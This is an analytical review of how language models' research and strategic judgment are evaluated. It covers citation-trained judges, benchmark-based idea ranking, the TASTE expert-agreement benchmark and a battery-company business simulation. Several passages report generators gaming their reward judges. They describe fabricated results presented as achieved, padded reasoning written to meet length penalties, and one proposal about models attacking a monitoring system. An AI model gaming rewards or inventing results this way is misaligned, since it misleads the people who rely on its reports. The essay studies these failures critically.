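The best evidence that the judge learned something about quality is its performance on peer-review scores, because reviewers read the whole paper and are supposed to assess its merits. But the test used papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, with a typical gap of about six points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can separate excellent papers from poor ones may still be unable to rank the decent ones, and a researcher choosing between plausible ideas needs that ability.

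### Who judged the new ideas

To test the generator, Tong and colleagues gave it 200 papers from the period covered by its training and 200 later ones. The trained and untrained versions each proposed an idea for every paper, and three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which was better. The larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time for the earlier papers and 83.0% for the later ones.

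No people compared the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The evaluators were three other models, which were given the same instructions as the judge in training, to say which of the two papers would have more citations. The evaluation is circular because the generator had been trained to win this same comparison. The result shows that the generator's success didn't depend only on exploiting the peculiarities of one judge, but it isn't independent evidence that the ideas were good.

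A second comparison suggests that citations contributed less than the headline figures imply. The researchers trained another copy of the generator with a judge that had never seen the citation data, and this copy beat the original 73.0% of the time on the first set and 70.5% on the second. Two equally good generators would each win half the time, so by this rough measure about two thirds of the improvement came from optimizing for an ordinary language model's judgments.

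The trained generator also competed against the three evaluators. Its average win rate was 54.2%, up from 30.3% before training, although it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. These figures are hard to interpret because each evaluator voted on contests that included its own ideas.

Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that its majority vote picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That is a useful check, but it used real abstracts, which usually report what happened when somebody tried the idea. The generator wrote abstracts for work nobody had done, so it made up the results.

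One of the test papers argued that RLVR mostly amplifies what a model can already do. The trained generator proposed rewarding the model for exploring answers it was unsure about, and its abstract claimed that this method found more correct answers in mathematics, coding and science without losing accuracy. The untrained version made similar claims for its own idea. All three evaluators preferred the trained generator's proposal, mainly because it looked easier to adopt, and Gemini 3 Pro also called it "better-branded".

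The judge cannot learn to be sceptical of such claims from its training data, because every paper in it describes an idea that someone thought worth trying, completed and wrote up. Ideas that people never tried, or abandoned after a week because they didn't work, have no citation count. The judge has therefore learned to rank finished work, but the generator's ideas include ones that would fail immediately.

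Comparing ideas within a group is also probably harder than the comparisons used to measure the judge's accuracy. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32. Eight ideas that one model writes about one paper are likely to be much more closely matched. This training used the smaller judge, which was 77.3% accurate on the easier comparisons. Its accuracy on the generator's ideas is unknown because those ideas have no citations.

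A generator that trains against such a judge will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, as Meta's research-plan model did. A stronger model exposed the problem in Meta's case, but here the evaluators would probably reward a fashionable abstract for the same reason the judge does. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest carrying out some of them. The fairest test would include ideas from both the trained and untrained generators, without telling the people carrying them out which were which.

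### Benchmark results instead of citations

In machine learning, many papers report how well a method performs on a public benchmark, so it is possible to ask which idea worked better instead of which became more popular. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a dataset from Papers with Code, a site that ranked methods by their results and has since closed:

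1. They collected the rankings for hundreds of benchmarks in language processing and the papers behind each entry.
2. A language model described the goal of each benchmark and the idea in each paper, leaving out the results and the names of the authors and methods.
3. They paired ideas that had competed on the same benchmark and labelled the one with the higher score as the winner.

This produced 11,488 pairs. People checked the test descriptions against the original papers and corrected or removed the errors they found in about 8% of them. Qwen3-8B, after being trained to pick the winner, reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A pair again counted as correct only if the model was right in both orders.

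The advantage mostly disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. GPT-5 scored 15 points lower than on the original test, so the new pairs were probably harder, but the trained model's score dropped by twice as much. One likely reason is that the original test pairs came from the same rankings as the training pairs. No idea appeared in both sets, but the model could still have learned which kinds of method do well on a particular benchmark. It may have learned more than that, because a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs that another research team had built from several fields.

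The model's reasoning was unreliable. The reward depended mainly on the final answer, with a small bonus for the right format. One version of the model stopped giving reasons at all, and when the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences until it had written enough. Another version tended to justify its choice by saying that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Both versions were right about 71% to 73% of the time, so a model that predicts well may still give explanations that aren't worth reading.

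Benchmark results are a better label than citations for judging whether a method works, since fashion and reputation can't raise a score. But they are much narrower, because most research questions have no ranking. A method can also top a ranking because it uses a larger model. The results still cover only methods that somebody finished and published, so even the lower-scoring ones worked to some extent. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to choose which machine-generated ideas to test, but they haven't yet measured how much this would help.

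### Comparing ideas with the same goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, return to citations but try to separate the idea from the topic. They object that Tong and colleagues' judge compares papers with different aims, so it can reward a popular subject or confident claims about results. Their own reward model reads a research goal and an idea for achieving it, and predicts which of five citation levels the paper reached, from at most about one citation every three years to 40 or more a year.

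The reward model picked the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for random guessing. But much of this accuracy could still come from the topic. In the same study, a simple statistical model that used only the words in the goal was right 34.5% of the time, and adding the words of the idea raised this only to 36.2%. The idea may help the reward model more, because it processes much more than individual words, but there is no way to tell without a version that is given only the goal.

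This matters because the ideas that compete during the generator's training all share a goal, so nothing the reward model learned about popular goals helps rank them. Each real paper also supplied only one idea for its goal, so the reward model's training data never included a better and a worse idea for the same goal, which is the comparison it has to make.

Kale and colleagues took two steps to avoid a circular evaluation. They split about 100,000 computer science papers in half, using one half to train the reward model and the other to train and test the generator, so that the generator couldn't benefit from papers the reward model had memorised. They also compared each generated idea with the real idea from a paper that had the same goal. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1) judged whether the generated idea was likely to contribute at least as much as the real one, with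 instructions to answer no if in doubt.

By majority vote of three evaluators, 30.7% of the untrained generator's ideas passed. Training it to imitate real ideas lowered this to 26.6%, and training it with the reward model then raised it to 51.7%. All three ranked the final version first, but GPT-4.1 passed 81.8% of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the pass rate.

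The pass rate also doesn't show which papers the generator matched. A second score gives each successful idea between 1 and 5 points according to the citation level of the real paper. The generator's final version averaged 0.763 points over all its ideas, and 51.7% of them passed, so each success was worth 0.763 / 0.517 = 1.48 points on average. The average level of all the real papers was 2.93. An average of 1.48 means that at least three quarters of the successes were against papers in the two lowest levels, which have fewer than five citations a year. The evaluators knew each paper's level and were told to set a higher standard for the more cited ones, so they may have just deferred to the label. Either way, there is little evidence that the generator can match influential papers.

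Comparing an idea with a real one gives the evaluators a definite standard, which Tong and colleagues' evaluation lacked, but it doesn't replace trying the idea. One of the final generator's proposals contained the claim that a system for detecting faked faces achieved "state-of-the-art performance" on two datasets. Nobody had built the system, and the generator's instructions had forbidden that phrase. The evaluators still judged the idea impactful.

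### Filtering research by predicted impact

People may also want to use such judges on human work. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents learned taste as a way to sort the growing number of papers in fields where nobody can formally verify quality.

Hullman (2026) warns against confusing two kinds of automatic filter. The first checks for basic integrity, such as whether the references exist and the stated results can be reproduced. A paper that fails has a real problem, though one that passes may still be bad. The second uses signs that a machine can detect to judge whether the science is good, and Hullman argues that the signs people usually propose are too poorly justified for that. Her examples include preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, but the argument applies at least as strongly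 to citations, because a paper with few citations has not failed any test of its validity.

A citation judge could also make its own predictions come true. If funders and researchers followed its advice, the topics it rated highly would attract more work, and the people doing that work would cite each other. Its measured accuracy would rise even if the ideas were no better, and there would be no record of how the neglected ideas might have done to reveal its mistakes.

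## Research proposals: using agreement among experts as the standard

A proposal for new research has no citations or results yet, so funders usually ask experts to judge it. Those experts often disagree, which makes it hard to measure whether a language model could give equally good advice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases on which AI safety researchers agree and tested models on those. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

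### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

The team built the benchmark as follows:

1. They collected 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and suggested questions that might have led to it. After filtering, and with some questions that the team wrote, 45 were left.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question. Further rounds of automatic selection, with some human feedback, cut these to the best three, partly by favouring proposals that resembled the human ones.
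3. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, four researchers to each question. A 1 meant a typical language model's idea, and a 5 meant one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.
4. The four researchers split into two pairs. The partners discussed their disagreements, and then each revised their own scores.

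One question was how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. One proposal was to measure whether a model attacks such a system more successfully after reading records of its own earlier work inside it. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it.

The team then paired two proposals for the test if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different questions. These rules gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

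### What the agreement figures mean

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, so partners could not raise the figure by talking each other into the same opinion. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
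| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |
| Final benchmark, only pairs that another researcher had scored in full | 83% |

The 53% means that one researcher's first opinion barely predicted another's. Discussion alone didn't help. Only the confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better than chance, perhaps because talking to a partner showed researchers which of their opinions they could defend. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so pooling two opinions doesn't explain the rise. But the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so the increase from 59% could easily be luck.

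The final benchmark has higher agreement mainly because of the two-point gap. Its 77% agreement was calculated in an unusual way. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals when they came from different questions, so the team drew a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. If one of them was a harsher marker, this added errors, so the 77% may be too low. The more usual measure, which needs one other person to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

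Both figures may also be too high, because the team chose its filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement among these same ten researchers. A new group might agree less.

### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time or clearer writing could fix most of these disagreements.

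The two largest groups of disagreements are harder to fix. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. For example, one researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. Both kept their rankings even though they understood each other's reasons.

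Low agreement is normal for this kind of work. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts agreed on overall quality in 56.8% of 3,888 comparisons, though this figure isn't strictly comparable because they could also call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the rest, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. Some apparent disagreement may therefore just mean that the ideas are about equally good. That is likely in TASTE too, where 72% of scores were 2 or 3.

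### How the models did

Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Most of the 19 models were near 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was last at 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The ranking means very little. If 19 people flipped a coin for each pair, the best of them would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range of the models' scores. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many pairs, and more if the same proposals kept reappearing.

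When Fable 5 could see the questions, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs from the same question. A possible reason, based on the models' explanations, is that when both proposals answered the same question, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, although they were told to judge the ideas themselves. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points, or about three pairs. Baig and colleagues take the 69% as a sign that future models could catch up with researchers. But Fable 5 scored only 61% on the same 74 pairs when the questions were hidden, so the 69% is probably partly luck.

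The benchmark is large enough to show that a typical model matched these labels much less often than the researchers did. It is less clear that Fable 5 did worse than the researchers. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without those pairs Fable 5 scores 62% and the researchers 70%. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models worked alone. The newest model in the study came out in July 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

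### What the filters remove

Filtering gives more reliable labels but discards most of the hard decisions. After discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question gave 285 comparisons. Only 58 came from a strongly confident researcher, and only 18 of those had a two-point gap. People choosing projects need help with two proposals that both look like a 3 far more often than with a 4 and a 2, and a model could get every TASTE pair right without being any use on the close ones. Adding the close pairs back wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers agreed on them about as often as they would by chance, which leaves no reliable label to test against.

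Filtering by confidence also gives more weight to confident people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, and that researcher and two others together supplied 79. Four of the ten supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers' scores disagreed with the label, so a model that shared the majority's view would lose marks on all 16.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right. They came from only two organisations and may share mistaken assumptions. Nobody carried out the proposals, just as nobody carried out the research plans that Meta trained a model to write. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

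Kanke's own study avoids this by trying to run every proposed experiment. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, read recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Separate copies of two of these models then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, and a panel of three models judged their value. The proposing models' first choices were the panel's favourites more often than expected by chance, but there was no evidence that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. This approach needs experiments that are quick to run (here at most 45 minutes on one GPU), and the value of a result is still a matter of opinion.

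### TastyBench: citations without the results

*TastyBench*, a small study from December 2025, used citations instead of expert opinion as its standard. It ranked 38 papers on training language models to reason by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. A model summarised each paper's main idea without the results, and other models chose between pairs of summaries. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the citation ranking.

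Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told to consider only citations. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often contain hints about the results, its ranking reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers concluded that these models don't have superhuman research taste. They didn't claim that the models were worse than people, because no people had tried the task. They also suspect that citations are a flawed proxy, and all 38 papers described work that had succeeded well enough to publish.

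### TIGER: one researcher's taste at a time

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, don't need experts to agree, because they treat each person's taste as a separate target. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas, which five different models had written in response to 400 requests from users of a research tool. The team trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings of ideas for 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. The table shows how often each reward model put two ideas in the order the person did:

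| Reward model trained on the ratings of | Matches PhD 1 | Matches PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Three language models (range) | 54–67% | 46–62% |

These results show that a model can learn to predict a researcher's preferences from enough examples. However, most of what it learned was not specific to that researcher, since each researcher's reward model predicted the other researcher's preferences nearly as well. Part of it may not be about research either, because the five models that wrote the ideas ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a reward model could have done fairly well by recognising the stronger model's work. The team also used the 80 test requests to choose the best version of each reward model, which inflates the figures somewhat.

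Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small idea generator. Another model rewrote each idea in plain language before it was scored, so that persuasive wording wouldn't earn a higher reward. A separate judge penalised faults such as presenting hoped-for results as real ones, which the generator trained on citations tended to do. The PhD researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, by then an old model, in 19 of 30 comparisons and 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce an overall result at least that favourable about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the ideas suited them better. The team acknowledges that finding out whether the ideas are any good would require carrying them out.

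### Why do citations look easier to predict?

The citation judge that Tong and colleagues trained picked the more cited of two papers about 83% of the time, far above any model's score on TASTE. Training explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.4 scored nearly as well on citations without special training.

Noise in the researchers' labels explains part of it too. Suppose that every TASTE pair has a right answer, and that the researcher who set the label and the one who checked it each find it independently with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

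$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.87$$

A judge that was right 83% of the time would then match 0.83 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0.13 = 74% of the labels. Noise of this kind would lower that judge's score by about 9 points, but the best model scored 23 points below 83%.

Expert opinion is sometimes easier to predict. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a judge trained on citations agreed with human annotators in 46 of 60 cases about which of two ideas would have more impact. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing finished research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

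A more likely explanation is that the TASTE proposals are unusually similar. One model wrote them all, and the team selected them for quality and polished them to the same format. In Tong and colleagues' main test, by contrast, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and the abstracts usually reported results. TastyBench fits this explanation, because predicting citations became hard when the papers were all on one topic and the results were missing. But TastyBench differed from Tong and colleagues' test in several ways, so we can't tell which differences mattered.

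The models also seem to have useful information about novelty that they don't use when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' answers about novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' own choices. Those choices followed the models' answers about importance, which barely matched the researchers' preferences. Zyskind (2026) found something similar in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 open research questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

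To separate these explanations, researchers could run both tests on the same pairs of older papers. They could remove the results and have experts score and discuss the papers as in TASTE, then have models predict both the experts' preferences and the citation counts. The experiment would also show how well experts predict citations, which TastyBench could not show. To avoid leakage, the papers would have to be newer than the models' training data.

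## Business strategy: testing decisions in a simulation

A company choosing between two strategies can usually try only one, whereas researchers can, in principle, carry out both of the proposals they disagree about. If the company sells its factories to concentrate on software, it can't easily buy them back or find out how it would have done with them. The results take years to appear and depend partly on luck and on what competitors do. The company also has few comparable cases to learn from, because no two companies face quite the same decision.

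A simulation avoids these difficulties by replacing the market with a set of rules. Eight simulated years of business take an hour or two to play, and a player can start again and try a different decision. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on a business-school simulation.

### How the battery simulation works

In Back Bay Battery, the player runs a fictional battery maker for eight years. At first, about 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a new technology that few customers want yet. Each year has the same steps:

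1. The player reads reports on sales, profits, customers' preferences and market news.
2. The player enters 14 numbers. These are a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and a research budget for each of five possible improvements to each technology.
3. The simulation calculates the year's sales, profits and technical progress, which become the starting point for the next year.
4. The simulation fires the player if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in one year, if they stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the business loses money three years in a row.

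Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so the player can't pay for everything. Around year four, foreign competition reduces sales of the old batteries, and good management can limit the loss but not prevent it. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before customers want them, but their sales can then grow very quickly.

A player who ignores supercapacitors can make good profits for eight years but usually ends up with a weaker company. One who spends too much on them too early runs out of money and gets fired. Players usually do best by keeping the old business efficient while making small, early investments in the new one.

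Business schools use Back Bay Battery widely, so the models might have read about how to win it. To keep them from using that knowledge, the researchers rewrote the briefing and changed names, such as the company's to EnergyCo and supercapacitors to Quantum Storage Cells. Four of six models gave accurate descriptions when asked how to win Back Bay Battery, but none gave useful advice when asked about the EnergyCo simulation.

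This shows that the new name doesn't trigger the memory, but the simulation also showed the models a profitable old technology, a promising new one and three groups of customers, and they might have recognised the combination. A better check would have been to show the models the disguised briefing and ask what it reminded them of.

### What the score rewards

The simulation doesn't tell players whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. To rank the models, Allen and McDonald combined three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. They left the last of these out of total revenue to reduce the overlap between them. They put each result on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst run by any player and 1 is the best:

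$$\text{scaled result} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

The composite score is the plain average of the three scaled results. The table applies it to two invented players, one who ignored supercapacitors (A) and one who invested in both technologies (B):

| Result | Worst and best runs | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | −$50m and $150m | $150m → 1.0 | $90m → 0.7 |
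| Total revenue | $500m and $2,000m | $1,100m → 0.4 | $1,550m → 0.7 |
| Final-year supercapacitor revenue | $0 and $400m | $0 → 0 | $240m → 0.6 |
| Composite score | | 0.47 | 0.67 |

B wins with these weights, but A would win if profit counted for more than 60% of the score and the other two results shared the rest equally.

The score weights three results equally, but two of them, total revenue and final-year supercapacitor revenue, mostly reward growth. Among the models, final-year supercapacitor revenue correlated strongly with total revenue (0.76) but only weakly with profit (0.20). The score therefore reflects the view that a company should give up some profit now for a stronger position later. Many executives would agree, but an owner who planned to sell the company's assets in year nine might not. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score depends on the weights and recommend reading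 it alongside the three separate results.

### Which models did well

For comparison, Allen and McDonald collected the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading US university between 2018 and 2025. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the average student. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. But several models stronger on other benchmarks, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below that average. The 13 open models generally did worse than the commercial ones.

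Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the comparison with students is loose. The students were taking a course on innovation that covered this dilemma, so they probably expected the new technology to matter. They also played unsupervised, and some in later years may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to, although the conclusions are much the same whichever years are included.

The stronger models lost points mainly by neglecting supercapacitors. They made high profits from the old batteries but little from the new technology, and they also tended to get fired earlier in the simulation. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on supercapacitors "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". This was accurate in the early years, but the long lead time was also the reason to start the research early.

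### Did models get worse at strategy?

Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline. They suggest that developers may have tuned recent models for fields such as coding and science in ways that made them worse at handling uncertainty. Some details of the study make this less convincing.

The pattern doesn't follow release dates very well. The version names of o3 and o4-mini carry the same date, 16 April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 scored below the average student. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best, is a month newer than o3. The difference may depend more on a model's size or type than on its age.

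The results also changed when the researchers ran an easier version in which models couldn't be fired. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and neglected supercapacitors, but GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, came first. The overall winner, o3-mini, did noticeably worse. Its success in the main test owed a lot to cautious pricing, which kept it from being fired. In many runs it had invested very little in supercapacitors, even though the test was about balancing old and new businesses.

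In another check, the researchers told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. With this instruction, newer models tended to do better than older ones, but the average score was lower, partly because models such as o3-mini overspent on supercapacitors and were fired.

Allen and McDonald conclude that the newer models follow instructions more literally and adapt less well when the goal is open. A simpler explanation, that these models assumed a company wants profit unless told otherwise, can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly when they were told what to aim for. There is fairly strong evidence that several 2025 models are biased towards the existing business, but only weak evidence that models in general have become worse strategists.

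The newest models in the paper played in December 2025. *BBB Benchmark*, the project's results page, describes the same rise and "recent regression". GPT-5.2's win in the easier version suggests that a single new release could change this trend.

### Would a good player run a good company?

Allen and McDonald argue that the simulation tests strategy better than earlier benchmarks because decisions interact, commitments last for years, and feedback is late and unclear. Asking a model to rate a business plan tests only one judgement at a time. These are good reasons to prefer the simulation, but they don't show that success in it carries over to real companies. The study compares the models' scores with their results on science questions and chat ratings, not with the performance of any business.

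A bigger problem is that in every run of the simulation, the old business runs into trouble around year four and well-aimed research on supercapacitors pays off. In real markets, many promising technologies never make money, and a manager who refuses to fund them is sometimes right. A model that favoured new technology by default could do well in this simulation but ruin a real company.

To distinguish good judgement from a lucky habit, the test would need versions in which the new technology fails, with clues in the market news that a careful player could notice. Allen and McDonald propose something similar for future benchmarks, with randomised scenarios in many settings.

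Variety would matter even more if developers used a simulation's score as a training reward. A model that played Back Bay Battery thousands of times would learn the rules of one imaginary market and the designers' theory of how established companies fail. Changing the rules from game to game would force the model to learn something more general, though only about the possibilities the designers had thought of.

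The simulation also leaves out much of a strategist's job. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to the journal issue that published the study, points out that the simulation has no real rivals who react to the player's moves, no office politics and no ethical questions. The researchers' program gave each model all the available information, whereas a real strategist has to decide what information to look for.

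### Checking advice without a simulation

Strategic advice is faulty if it stays the same when the situation changes, and an evaluator can detect this without knowing any outcomes. A team led by Esade Business School in Barcelona tested language models for this fault and named the result "trendslop". According to Fortune (2026), the models favoured answers that matched business buzzwords over answers that suited the scenario. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that the models, which included GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, gave nearly identical recommendations across tens of thousands of requests, regardless of the industry or the level of detail in the request.

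This test works like the consistency checks on forecasts. If a hospital and an airline need different strategies, identical advice must be wrong for at least one of them, and the tester doesn't have to know which. But a model could pass the test by varying its advice at random. The test could also penalize advice that is common because it suits most companies.

Models favored fashionable advice in one test, but the strongest models did not invest in the new technology in the battery simulation. Both results can hold because a model can recommend innovation in general terms without giving anything up, whereas in the simulation it had to take the money from something else.

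People usually judge advice by asking experts, and models can imitate expert opinions fairly well. Allen and McDonald cite a study by Csaszar and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5's ratings of startup strategies correlated at 0.52 with expert judges' scores. In a study by Doshi and colleagues (2025), individual model ratings were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced a ranking similar to the experts'. Neither result shows that the experts or the models could predict which companies would succeed.

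Expert opinion can also reward bad advice that reads well. In an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) included a business case with a correct answer. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find that answer, yet their written recommendations got higher marks for quality. A newer model might solve the case, but training a model on such marks would still be risky, because they went up while the advice got worse.

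Real outcomes are a stricter test than simulations where there are enough of them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a study by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which machine-learning models, trained on many past acquisitions, predicted how the stock market would react to a deal. The models could outperform human decision-makers. The market reacts quickly, so the predictions are convenient to check, but its reaction is only investors' guess about whether the acquisition will work.

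Results from startups are closer to what people want to know. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) cites research by Blohm and colleagues (2022) on algorithms that predict which young companies will succeed. On average, the algorithms did at least as well as angel investors, who put their own money into such companies, but the algorithms systematically missed the extreme winners.

Accuracy is a poor proxy for returns when a few cases matter far more than the rest. Suppose 99 out of 100 startups return nothing and one returns 200 times the original investment. An algorithm that rejects all 100 is right 99% of the time but earns nothing, while an investor who puts the same amount into each doubles their money.

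### Which decisions companies will hand over

*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The essay treats these as separate questions. It sorts strategic decisions into four levels by how much they depend on understanding cause and effect:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if current trends continue? | Hiring staff to meet forecast demand |
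| 2 | What will happen if we do something familiar? | Spending more on marketing |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Copying a business model from another industry |
| 4 | What would make an entirely new future possible? | Inventing a new kind of product |

For example, a food delivery company may notice that customers with coupons order more often. A level 1 analysis would use this pattern to predict orders. Deciding whether to send more coupons takes a level 2 analysis, because many of those customers would have ordered anyway.

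The essay's second scale describes how much freedom a company gives an AI system. The system might only gather information, or it might also recommend options, make routine decisions within limits, or commit the company to major changes as a chief executive would. Before granting more freedom, a company must be able to score the system's decisions repeatedly, limit the damage from mistakes, define success in a way that is hard to game, and hold someone responsible.

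On this view, an AI system could adjust prices all day without understanding why customers buy, because the company can watch sales and cap the changes. The essay's main precedent is algorithmic trading, where firms handed decisions to machines once the machines got measurably better results. The prediction is essentially verifier's law applied to management. It is plausible, but the essay supports it mostly with reasoning and this one analogy, not with data on which decisions companies have delegated.

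If the prediction is right, companies may improve most at the things they can measure. A company could price its products better every month without noticing that customers will soon stop wanting them. GPT-5 played the battery simulation in roughly this way. In the same issue of the journal, Neshenko and Ryall model a market in which AI systems make the strategic decisions, and find that competition may settle into a stable pattern in which innovation stops.

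Back Bay Battery can't test level 4 strategy, because its designers decided in advance which technologies and customers exist. A player can't invent a third product or leave the battery business. A fixed simulation probably can't score a truly new idea, since its rules would have to cover something nobody had thought of. According to the essay, in real life, too, the evidence for such a strategy mostly doesn't exist until a company pays to launch it.

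### Can language models have original strategies?

McBride thinks current language models can't produce strategic breakthroughs. He accepts that they do many other strategic tasks well, such as summarising a market, applying a standard framework or suggesting a loyalty programme. His argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so it learns common patterns best.
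2. When it writes, it picks from the most likely continuations and rarely produces unusual ones.
3. A strategy gives a company a lasting advantage only if competitors aren't already following it, often because it contradicts what the industry believes.
4. A language model is therefore least likely to produce the ideas that are worth the most.

McBride cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues (2023) as evidence for the first two steps. The models they tested could decode a message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a common puzzle on the internet, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8 places, which are no harder. In another test, models gave the right birthday for 99% of very famous people but only about 23% of obscure ones.

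McBride's main business example is the first iPhone. In 2007 the industry believed that phones needed physical keys, removable batteries and plastic screens, and Apple rejected all three. A model trained on what people were writing at the time would probably have recommended a better keyboard. But McBride chose this example knowing that the iPhone had succeeded. Many other products that went against expert opinion must have failed, and an adviser who always recommended going against it would have backed those too.

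The argument also relies too heavily on how models learn from text. RLVR rewards a correct answer however rare it was in the training text, and AlphaEvolve's searches have improved on the best known solutions to some mathematical problems. The simulation results are evidence against an explanation based on architecture alone, since language models scored both far below and well above the average student.

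McBride may still be right about strategy, but for a different reason. Mathematicians can let a model produce unusual ideas because a program can throw out the bad ones. A company has no program that can pick the next iPhone out of a thousand strange proposals, so it has good reason to prefer a model that gives conventional advice.

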